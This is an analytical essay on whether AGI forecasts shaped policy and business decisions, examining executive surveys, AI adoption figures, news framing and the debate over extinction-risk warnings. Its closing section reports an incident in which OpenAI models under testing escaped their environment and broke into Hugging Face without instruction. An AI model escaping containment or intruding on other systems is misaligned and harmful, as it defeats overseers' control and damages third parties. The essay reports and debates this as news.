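People who think that AGI forecasts changed American policy often cite two long documents whose lead authors were former OpenAI researchers. In "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own AGI project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. "AI 2027", published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027.

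"Situational Awareness" came out five months before the commission's recommendation and contains a very similar idea. Some supporters of AI safety immediately blamed it for the recommendation because many important people had read it. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had shared it online that September. But she wasn't on the commission, and neither her post nor the resemblance shows that any commissioner took the idea from Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project is also the first comparison most Americans would make to a secret, expensive race to build a powerful technology.

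"AI 2027" appeared too late to affect the commission's report. It also came after von der Leyen's Paris speech in February, which contained the claim about human reasoning, so it can't have been the original source of her forecast.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. This establishes exposure, the first of the four steps towards showing influence, which no one has shown for most forecasts. The administration's action plan, published two months later, did not address AGI, so if the paper persuaded Vance, the plan shows little sign of it.

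## What executives believed and what companies did

Executives mostly plan in private, so evidence about their beliefs comes largely from surveys. One survey asked about AGI directly, but many more asked what companies were buying, whether they were hiring and what they expected AI to do for them.

### When INSEAD's alumni expected AGI

In July and August 2023 the business school INSEAD sent a survey about generative AI to 62,870 of its alumni and received 1,207 usable replies, mostly from people in senior jobs. Davis and Li (2024), in *Early Adoption of Generative AI by Global Business Leaders*, give the answers to the question "When do you estimate AGI systems will be built?":

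| Answer | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 2 years | 8% | 8% |
| In 2 to 5 years | 23% | 31% |
| In 5 to 10 years | 27% | 58% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 18% | 76% |
| In more than 20 years | 12% | 88% |
| Never | 11% | |

So 31% of respondents expected AGI by mid-2028 and 58% by mid-2033. If the guesses of those who chose five to ten years were spread evenly over that period, the median would be early 2032. That is about 15 years before 2047, the median AI researchers gave that October for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

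Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. INSEAD defined AGI as software with "human-like intelligence and capabilities", according to INSEAD Knowledge's *What Business Leaders Really Think About Generative AI*. That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, which also covers physical work. The alumni also had to choose from a list of answers. People with no firm opinion often pick the middle option, and the most popular of the five dated answers was the middle one, five to ten years.

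The low response rate is a bigger problem. Fewer than 2% of the alumni replied, and those who found AI exciting were presumably more likely to answer a survey about it. Davis and Li report a response rate of 8% of 40,000 people contacted, which can't be right, since 1,207 responses from 40,000 people is only 3%.

INSEAD Knowledge, the school's own publication, also reported differences between industries that the data don't support. It called the energy sector the most optimistic about AGI because 9.1% of respondents there expected it within two years. That was about three people, and the shares in finance and materials were higher. It also reported that the utilities sector expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, but that sector seems to have had only six respondents. Davis and Li found no statistically significant differences between industries. The differences between regions were only just statistically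 significant, with 39% of respondents in Asia expecting AGI within five years, compared with about 30% in Europe and 21% in North America.

When INSEAD asked the alumni about their concerns, 82% chose people misusing AI and 67% chose surveillance, hacking and privacy. Only 30% chose AI becoming too powerful and outsmarting people, and 28% chose job losses. The survey results imply that at least about 28% of the sample expected AGI within ten years without choosing the concern about being outsmarted. These respondents may have had a modest idea of AGI, which INSEAD's definition allowed.

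Later surveys of business leaders have mostly covered returns, budgets and jobs. INSEAD asked directors of 83 firms about strategy, the workforce and obstacles to using AI, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The consultancy BCG came closer to asking about AGI in its 2026 survey, which asked executives whether more than half the roles in their organisation "will be gone or transformed by AI" by 2030. But "transformed" could mean as little as new software, so an executive could agree without expecting AGI. The 2023 answers are more than three years old, but they are still about the most direct evidence of when business people expected AGI.

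### Budgets and plans

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 CEOs, at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Their companies planned to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025. This is a large increase, but a company that expected software to do most of its office work within five years might well spend more.

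Half of the CEOs BCG surveyed said their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". In its press release, BCG wrote that they believe their jobs are on the line if AI does not pay off, which is slightly different because a CEO could get the strategy right by refusing to buy tools that don't work. BCG also wrote that 94% of CEOs would keep investing even without returns in the next year, but its chart for that question covers all 2,360 respondents, not just CEOs.

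Fear of competitors explains some of the spending. CEOs whose rivals are buying AI can feel pressure to do the same without having any opinion about AGI. In Britain, 44% of CEOs said they were confident that AI would pay off, while 26% said they felt pressure to act or risk falling behind. The figures were 52% and 23% in the United States, and 76% and 3% in India.

BCG also asked executives to name the three AI risks that concerned them most:

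| Risk | 2026 | Change from 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 53% | −12 |
| Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions | 41% | −7 |
| Regulation and compliance | 39% | −5 |
| Technological failure | 38% | +6 |
| Geopolitical instability | 17% | +10 |
| Environmental impact | 13% | +8 |

Executives had not necessarily become less worried about controlling AI. Each person could name only three risks, so anyone who added geopolitics had to drop something else.

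BCG sells advice on AI, and its first recommendation to CEOs is to make AI their key priority. Its survey is still a useful record of what large companies intended to do, though they could easily state intentions without acting on them.

Gartner found a wider gap between plans and practice. In its survey, 17% of organisations had already deployed AI agents and more than 60% expected to have done so within two years, the fastest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. Businesses sometimes meet such expectations. In early 2025, about 9% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI by the summer, and roughly that share were. But most of those businesses were small, and using AI for something is much easier than deploying agents.

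### Why adoption figures range from 18% to 78%

The Census Bureau's figures come from a survey of American businesses that it runs every two weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares its result for late 2025 with those of two other surveys:

| Who answered | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | 18% | Firms that use AI in any business function |
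| Individuals | 41% | Workers who use generative AI for work |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | 54% | Workers whose employer uses language models |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | 78% | Workers whose employer uses any AI |

The official figure has changed little since, staying between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

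Allen thinks the main reason for the differences is that some surveys count firms and others count workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of workers, and large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, an economy might have one firm of 990 people and 99 firms of ten. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but 59% of employees work for a firm that has.

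But this can't be the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts the figure at 32% after weighting the Bureau's own data by employment. That closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

Question wording probably explains a good part of the rest. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of technologies, including robotics and the creation of visual content, and counted a firm as an AI user if it used any of them. The Census Bureau used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function in November 2025, the rate of AI use reported by manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel some pressure to say they use AI.

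A vendor could accurately quote 78% and a sceptic 18%. It is also easy to lose track of what the figures measure. Allen describes the 78% as the share of the labour force working at firms that use AI, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the same Atlanta Fed survey result as 78% of US firms.

All these figures include companies that barely use AI. In the Census Bureau's data, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, according to the other summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Among workers, 41% had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

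### What executives expected AI to do

Yotzov and colleagues offer better evidence of what executives believe than the consultancies do. They surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run three of the four survey panels and don't pay the respondents. The American and British executives have forecast their own firms' sales and employment fairly accurately in the past, but they have no such record for AI.

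More than 90% of the executives surveyed said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and reduce employment by 0.7%.

An executive who expected AGI by the end of 2028, with machines matching people at most cognitive work, would be unlikely to forecast a productivity gain of only 1.4%. The averages understate some bolder views, because the most extreme answer available was a change of more than 5%. The researchers counted that answer as 7.5%, even if the executive expected to dismiss half the staff. But only 8% chose the largest cut in employment, while 63% expected no effect.

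This suggests that few executives were planning for AGI within three years. It doesn't show that INSEAD's alumni had changed their minds since 2023, because the two surveys reached different people and AGI could exist for some time before most firms used it.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who replied doesn't explain the gap. Even so, the share expecting cuts over the next year rose to 39%.

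Other surveys gave mixed results. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* reports that the share of CEOs who expected AI to reduce hiring fell from 46% in 2024 to 20% in a later EY-Parthenon survey. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that more American CEOs surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG expected AI to lead to hiring than to firing. But in KPMG's larger global survey the previous summer, 35% of chief executives said they planned AI-related cuts in some areas over the next two to five years. The outlook may be worse for junior staff. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers most often answered that AI would have no effect on hiring over the next two years, but 43% of large firms in the information economy expected to hire fewer entry-level workers.

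### Job cuts made in anticipation of AI

Some companies may have acted on what they expected of AI before it had done much for them. Early in 2026 Harvard Business Review published findings from a survey of 1,006 senior executives by Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute. Only 2% of organisations had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, according to a press release in HRTech Cube's *Study*. Nearly 90% had "reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future AI productivity gains". Tom's Hardware, which dates the survey to December 2025, wrote that the data often suggest companies have "jumped the gun".

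If the survey is right, many people have already missed out on job offers because of what executives believe about the future of AI. That would be a changed action, which is the fourth kind of influence and the hardest to show. The influence would come from productivity forecasts, since nobody asked these executives about AGI.

The 2% figure covers only large cuts, while the 90% figure includes any slowdown in hiring, so the contrast between them is less striking than it looks. A company that left one post vacant might count towards the 90%. To compare the effects of real and expected AI, the survey would need to report cuts of the same size for both.

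The 90% is also hard to reconcile with other surveys from around the same time. More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey said that AI had not affected employment at their firms, and only 14% of McKinsey's respondents reported a smaller workforce because of AI. An executive who froze hiring because of what AI might do next year could honestly say that AI itself had not affected employment yet, which may explain part of the difference. But this would have to be true of most companies to reconcile the results, and the four-country survey has the stronger sample.

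The Return on AI Institute also has a commercial interest. Its press release describes it as the "thought leadership partner" of Scaled Agile, a training company, and reports that organisations that train both leaders and employees get more value from AI.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though on a narrower question. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, gave some German tax advisers information about how much of their firms' work could be automated. The advisers had underestimated this, and the information raised their estimates of the risk of automation. It didn't change their short-term hiring plans, but they expected higher productivity and better financial results, and reported stronger intentions to train staff and adopt new technology.

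This shows that a claim about AI can change what employers believe and what they say they will buy. But the advisers were reporting plans, and they had learned about automation potential rather than the date of AGI. Their hiring plans also did not change, which is evidence, at least in this profession, against the idea that employers cut hiring as soon as they hear that machines could do the work.

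### Other reasons for buying AI and cutting jobs

Companies had many reasons to adopt AI that didn't involve AGI, such as better tools. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter, according to Yotzov and colleagues. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product because they could build what they needed with AI coding tools. A manager can make that decision by trying the tools, without reading any forecasts.

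Falling prices helped too, but Michael Chui, one of McKinsey's authors, said that companies' use of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) had risen even faster than the cost per token had fallen. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

INSEAD's data allow a rough test of whether short timelines and adoption go together. If expecting AGI soon led people to use AI, use should be highest in the regions where respondents expected AGI earliest. Among the three regions with the most respondents, those in Asia expected AGI earliest and used generative AI most in private life. But respondents in North America, who expected AGI later than those in Europe or Asia, used it slightly more at work, at 67% compared with 63% in Europe and 66% in Asia. The differences in use were not statistically significant. A better test would compare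 individuals, since someone's employer and job also affect whether they use AI.

Companies also cut jobs for many reasons. According to a benchmark report covered by Allwork.Space, 59% of companies that reduced frontline staff in 2025 cited falling revenue. AI was the third most common reason for workforce reductions. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI alone couldn't explain the cuts.

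Payroll data show a 16% relative fall in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, and some economists attribute this to generative AI. But Hamel and Zanini cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Nearly half of the fall had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cutbacks at large technology companies are more likely causes, because few companies could have automated so much work so quickly.

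Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In a Resume.org poll of 1,000 hiring managers reported by People Matters, 59% said they framed cuts around AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to budget constraints. This is a commercial poll and not strong evidence by itself, but the motive is plausible, since a chief executive sounds more impressive attributing layoffs to AI than to falling sales.

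If that is common, "in anticipation of AI" may sometimes be an excuse too. Executives have less reason to make excuses in an anonymous survey than in a press release, but they may have come to believe their own explanation. Angelo (2026) reports that in a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80% had reduced their workforce, and the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. That result is consistent with companies cutting too early or cutting for reasons other than AI.

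### "95% of AI pilots fail"

Sceptical claims about AI spread in much the same way as optimistic ones. In July 2025 MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*. It reported that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

The claim soon changed. On 18 August Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" and that most of the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. The next day Fortune (2025) reported that 5% of organisations saw "transformative returns", while 95% saw no effect on profit and loss from formal AI investments. On 21 August Fortune (2025) summarised the finding as 95% of AI pilots failing and wrote that the finding had spooked investors.

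These versions mean very different things. If a company runs 20 pilots and one makes a large profit, 95% of its pilots have failed but the company still has a return. A tool that saves one department $50,000 a year is neither transformative nor worthless. In the original claim, success meant a measurable effect on profit and loss. A useful tool can easily fall short of that if nobody tracks the time it saves.

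The sample was small and not random. Virtualization Review (2025) reports that the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune's first article instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations that PPC Land says were interviewed, it amounts to two or three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could have been from about 1% to 16%.

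The researchers also found that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The benefits of using personal accounts wouldn't appear as a return on a formal investment, so "95% of organizations are getting zero return" leaves out much of the AI that employees were using.

MIT NANDA develops protocols that let AI agents work together, and Fortune pointed out that NANDA might gain from suggesting that current methods weren't working. The magazine found no indication that NANDA had skewed the survey. MIT's name probably helped the claim spread, as it did when AIMultiple credited Arm's sponsored briefing to MIT.

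It is harder to tell how much the report moved share prices, because investors respond to many things in the same week. But the report evidently got their attention, and sceptical forecasts, like optimistic ones, can affect investment.

Even smaller surveys become news. The Next Web reported on a survey of 29 respondents in which 48% of executives expected AI agents to reduce headcount over the next three years, though the article warned that a single answer could move the percentages by three points.

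Other surveys give very different results for how many companies benefit from AI, partly because they set different standards:

| Survey | Share reporting a benefit | What counts as a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | 5% | Measurable effect on profit and loss |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2025–26 | At most 11% | Higher sales per employee over three years |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | 37% | Some contribution to operating profit |
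| Return on AI Institute, 2025–26 | 90% | "Value" from AI |

Yotzov and colleagues have the best sample of the four, and their result is much closer to MIT NANDA's 5% than to the Return on AI Institute's 90%. MIT NANDA may therefore have been roughly right that few companies had gained much from their AI spending by 2025, despite its weak evidence. But many of the executives who reported no productivity gain so far still expected one within three years, which the claim that "95% of AI pilots fail" does not convey.

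## How news coverage framed AGI and how safety arguments were received

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail reached most people through the news, as claims about AI usually do. Journalists choose whom to quote, what to compare AI with and what to emphasise, and these choices suggest to readers what sort of issue AI is. Sociologists call this framing. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic, and interviewed AI professionals before and after ChatGPT's release. They found three main disputes over how to frame AI: how developers make it, whether it has anything like a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

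AGI timelines matter most in the dispute over how fast to develop AI, because slowing down sounds premature if AGI is fifty years away and urgent if it is three. But most framing studies examine articles, not readers, so they can't show that the coverage led anyone to expect AGI sooner.

### Industry sources in British news

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Their Reuters Institute report, *An Industry-Led Debate*, concludes that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI and left little room for public action. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to a later Reuters Institute essay, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the unique sources came from industry, almost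 twice as many as from academia.

"Unique" means that each source counts once, so an executive quoted fifty times has the same weight as a professor quoted once. The industry's share of all quotations could therefore have been higher or lower than a third. The study shows who was well placed to tell British readers when to expect AGI, but it covered AI in general and predates ChatGPT by four years.

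*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, a closer reading of British news by the same team, argues that journalists' choice of sources and comparisons built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem. If a newspaper reports in separate stories that AI can read X-rays, drive a lorry and pick shares, a reader who sees "AI" in each headline may imagine one very capable system rather than three unrelated programs.

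Someone with that picture might find an early date for AGI easy to believe, since little would seem left to invent. The same picture could also help explain why a payment website passed as an "AGI milestone" in Arm's sponsored briefing. Both points are guesses.

### More warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied a much larger sample of 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) and date from the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the six months after it.

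The researchers picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and ran them through software that labels the kind of situation each one describes. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, for example, the software marks a warning, the artists as the speakers and the images as the topic. Two people then read 400 sentences containing language about danger, half from before the release and half from after it, and classified each by hand. The ranges below give both readers' results:

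| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

Warnings roughly tripled as a share of the situations the software labelled. The abstract reports tenfold growth in coverage, but the monthly averages imply a little over sixfold. That growth increased the number of alarming articles more than any change in tone did. By these figures, the sites published about 50 articles a month with language about danger before ChatGPT and about 380 afterwards. If the share of articles with such language had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been nearly 320.

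Much of the new alarm had nothing to do with AGI. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and secondarily to vague threats. The software gives the same label to warnings about plagiarised homework and human extinction. It also doesn't record dates, so the study can't show whether journalists made AGI sound closer.

It does show that coverage turned towards the people who make timeline claims. Quotations and other reported statements became more common, as did mentions of powerful people such as chief executives and politicians. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Brennen, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in Britain and the United States. When attention is this concentrated, the whole field can seem to have changed its mind about AGI when only one or two experts have.

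The sample leaves out sites that charge for access, including the New York Times, but it includes Forbes, which had the most AI coverage of the 18 sites before ChatGPT. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after many prominent scientists and executives signed a statement about extinction, so most of the increase in warnings must have come before the statement.

### How the New York Times covered chatbots

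Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, fills part of that gap with a close reading of 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis also studied the web pages of six chatbots and the public statements of 17 prominent men. Most of them run or invest in technology companies, but the list includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bareis found four elements in the hype:

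- Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although they work by predicting text. ChatGPT's page invited people to "Ask me anything".
- Journalists and users panicked over strange behaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, told a Times reporter to leave his wife.
- The press described competition between companies as a battle or an arms race.
- Public figures said that AI would bring either an apocalypse or something close to salvation.

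The Times used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race". A race implies that someone will reach the finishing line fairly soon. Journalists supplied much of the imagery in this case, so vendors don't deserve all the blame for making AGI sound imminent.

Bareis chose the 86 articles by hand from several hundred search results, favouring those about what chatbots could do, so the study can't show how common each element was in the newspaper as a whole. It is also weak evidence about motives. Bareis uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of "bullshit" to argue that people who hype AI don't care whether their claims are true. Their public statements can't establish that, and it seems an unlikely description of Bengio, who raised his worries with the US Senate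 twice in 2023. The study's definition of hype also requires the promise to be exaggerated and implausible, which assumes an answer to whether AGI is near.

### How the extinction warning reached governments

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

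Politicians took up the subject quickly. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the May sentence in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament that September, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), neither a US government document from 2016 nor a European Commission document from 2021 had listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

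Some people think safety arguments succeeded because short timelines made an old concern urgent. Philosophers had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for years. If it takes ten years to learn how to control AGI, governments can wait twenty years to start when AGI is thirty years away, but they should have started five years ago if it is only five years away.

The logic is sound, but the evidence that it influenced von der Leyen is weak. The sentence she quoted contains no date and doesn't mention AGI. She could have been responding to ChatGPT, to the fame of the signatories or to the months of alarming coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues measured. Quoting the warning also doesn't show that she acted on it. A few seconds later, Kayser-Bril notes, she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the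 EU's AI Act.

Short timelines can also work against safety. The forum post *AGI Hype* argues that fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but that governments then put safety second because they see AGI as a prize in an arms race. For example, a congressional advisory commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.

### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

Even before ChatGPT, some experts worried that dramatic stories about AI drew attention away from present problems. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, reports this concern from interviews in which one expert said that superintelligence is easy to talk about but isn't necessarily where the greatest risk lies. After ChatGPT, critics also accused AI companies of causing the distraction on purpose.

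Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI with tobacco. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to respond by calling for more research, and other industries copied them for decades. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a new method. By talking about enormous future dangers, they make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and suggest that only their companies can control what they have built.

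The timing fits, because in spring 2023 EU politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Elon Musk and some other executives signed the letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

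Executives who asked everyone to stop and then carried on may have been sincere, though their behavior invites suspicion. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals without making anyone much safer, so an executive could want a general pause and still refuse to go first. Kayser-Bril also concedes that the executives probably never met to plan a strategy.

Kayser-Bril also attributes the May statement to "the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic", but a nonprofit published it and many of the signatories were academics. A similar change turned a paper by Microsoft's researchers into a claim by Microsoft. It matters more here because the argument depends on who was speaking.

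*AGI Hype* sets out the companies' incentives more carefully by comparing four possible futures:

| | Lawmakers concentrate on today's AI | Lawmakers concentrate on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI never arrives | Bad for AI companies, which face strict rules | Good for AI companies, which sell ordinary AI under loose rules |
| AGI arrives | Unclear | Unclear |

If AGI never arrives, the companies do better in the right-hand column. The other row gives them no reason to prefer either column, so the author concludes that they should want lawmakers to think about AGI. But the word "loose" is a problem, because a law against training models above a certain size would cost the companies money from the day it took effect, whether or not AGI was possible.

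The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis recounts that large technology companies lobbied against it and that the governor vetoed it in 2024. The companies' opposition would be odd if they wanted lawmakers to concentrate on future catastrophes. One could reply that they welcome talk of catastrophe but oppose laws to prevent it. That may be true of some of them, but it would make the distraction theory very hard to disprove, since both supporting and opposing such a bill would count in its favour.

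### Why the warnings might still be right

In a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature*'s editors called such warnings fearmongering that helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. One of the strongest replies was *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), by the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

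Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow it when they treat chest pain as a possible heart attack, although most patients are not having one. NASA failed to follow it in 1986, when officials launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. All seven crew members died. NASA's managers had been aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

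For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard, based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome such as human extinction. That is 500,000 times Price's limit. The researchers were guessing, but even if they overestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand, it would still be 500 times the limit.

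Many people who give these warnings have no AI to sell. Price names Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and Bengio is another. Alarm about AI does bring academics and nonprofits grants and invitations, but these are small beside the sums that OpenAI and Anthropic raise. It would also be strange to ignore Russell's warning because Altman said something similar.

A warning can be true even if a seller has a motive for giving it. If a cigarette company had announced in 1953 that smoking causes cancer, it would have been right, whatever it hoped to gain. A commenter on *AGI Hype* made the same point about timelines, writing that the existence of dishonest forecasters would not change the commenter's own view that AGI is imminent. The author replied that the post took no position on when AGI would arrive and only asked policymakers to consult people outside the industry.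 The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen in November 2025 wanted the same thing.

The principle requires governments to take a risk seriously but doesn't specify how much to spend on it or what to do first. Someone could also use it to justify stopping almost any new technology by imagining a bad enough outcome. Price answers that the experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Price also thinks people should worry about both kinds of risk, but *Nature*'s editors could fairly reply that attention is scarce. Researchers can test whether worrying about one reduces attention to the other.

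### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three survey experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research:

1. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks from AI, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The fourth saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content.
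2. They asked participants to rate existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The questions covered whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.
3. They compared the answers of the people who had read about existential risks with those of the people who had seen no headlines.

If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, reading about it should make those harms seem less serious. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, a few of their 69 preregistered hypotheses would probably have looked significant by chance.

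| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks and, if anything, more worried about immediate harms too. Only the last row shows any sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In May 2024, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the question three weeks later with a larger sample. Based on the published figures for that repeat, a drop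 of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. INSEAD alumni had ranked their concerns in much the same order in 2023.

This is good evidence against the idea that extinction headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about politicians, who were the main concern of critics such as Kayser-Bril. Survey respondents can worry about both subjects at once, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its limited hearing time between them, and a newspaper has to divide its front page. Hoes put the result more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release than in the paper's title, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

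Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also didn't test either claim about timelines. Two inexpensive experiments could do so. One would compare a warning about AGI in three years with the same warning about AGI in thirty, to see whether short timelines make people listen. The other would compare a warning from Altman with an identical one from Russell, to see whether people discount warnings that come from sellers.

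### "Warning shot" or marketing stunt

People reacted differently to an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in internal testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff hadn't told the models to do this and didn't notice for several days. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described it as the kind of "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about.

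Others thought OpenAI's announcement was an advertisement. "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models," one social media user told Platformer, a technology newsletter, arguing that a company dependent on investors gains from having a frighteningly powerful product. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the announcement had divided its audience. The two companies had presented the break-in as a "security incident" that they would address through a new partnership. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, wrote on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team", according to The National (2026).

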